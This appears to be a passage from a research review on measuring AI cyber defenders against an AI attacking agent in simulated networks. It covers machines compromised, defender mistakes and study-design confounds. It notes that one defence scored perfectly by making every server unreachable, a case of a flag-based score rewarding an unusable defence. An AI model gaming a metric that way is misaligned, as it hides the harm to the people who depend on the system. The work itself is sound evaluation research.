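Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026) ran the same attacking agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, with and without AI defenders. The defenders had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start.

| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
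| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Two linked organisations | None | About 48 h in five sessions | 16 |
| Two linked organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The fall from 16 compromised machines to none overstates what the defenders achieved, because the attacker had about seven times as long when there were no defenders. It compromised only three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mainly credit the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords, for keeping the attacker out.

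On the company network, each defended result comes from a single run. The defender may not have caused the fall from 11 machines to six, because an earlier undefended attack also reached only six after some workstations crashed. The tripling of the attack time is more promising, but it needs repeating.

The company network results also show that time to detection isn't enough to judge a defender. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender took about two hours. But alias2-mini never changed the network's passwords and later locked itself out. The attacker compromised as many machines as it had with no defender. Opus changed the passwords but left the monitoring system's factory login in place, and the attacker found a new password in that system's logs.

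In separate one-hour tests, the best defences cut the number of flags the attacker captured from six to zero on a network of six machines, and from 20 to zero on a network of 30. On the larger network, the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. A company that did the same would stop its own business, so scoring a trial only by flags would give a high score to a defence that few companies could use.

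The choice of network can affect the outcome more than the choice of defender. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. The attackers won all ten on a company network and none of the ten on a military one, whichever of two defender models they faced. A trial on either network alone could have found no difference between the defenders simply because every attack there ended the same way.

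*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a separate study of guidance based on game theory, comes closest to the paired design. It varied which side's agents received the guidance, including contests where neither side did and contests where only the defender did. But every team consisted of AI agents, so the study can't show the effect of giving AI to people. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) put people in the defender's role against an automated attacker, but in a 40-round game on a diagram of six points rather than on a working network.

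Large exercises already bring human attackers and defenders together. Kovacs (2026) reports in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that NATO's cyber defence centre added AI agents to its 2026 exercise in Estonia. According to Antipov, 23 attacking teams took part in a Russian exercise that summer, and the defenders identified 551 incidents. These events are for training, and their results can't separate the effect of AI from differences between teams. If organisers randomly chose which teams on each side could use AI, they could run a paired trial without recruiting anyone new. With about a dozen attacking teams per arm, they could detect only a very large effect from one exercise, but they could combine the results of several if they kept the rules and scoring the same.
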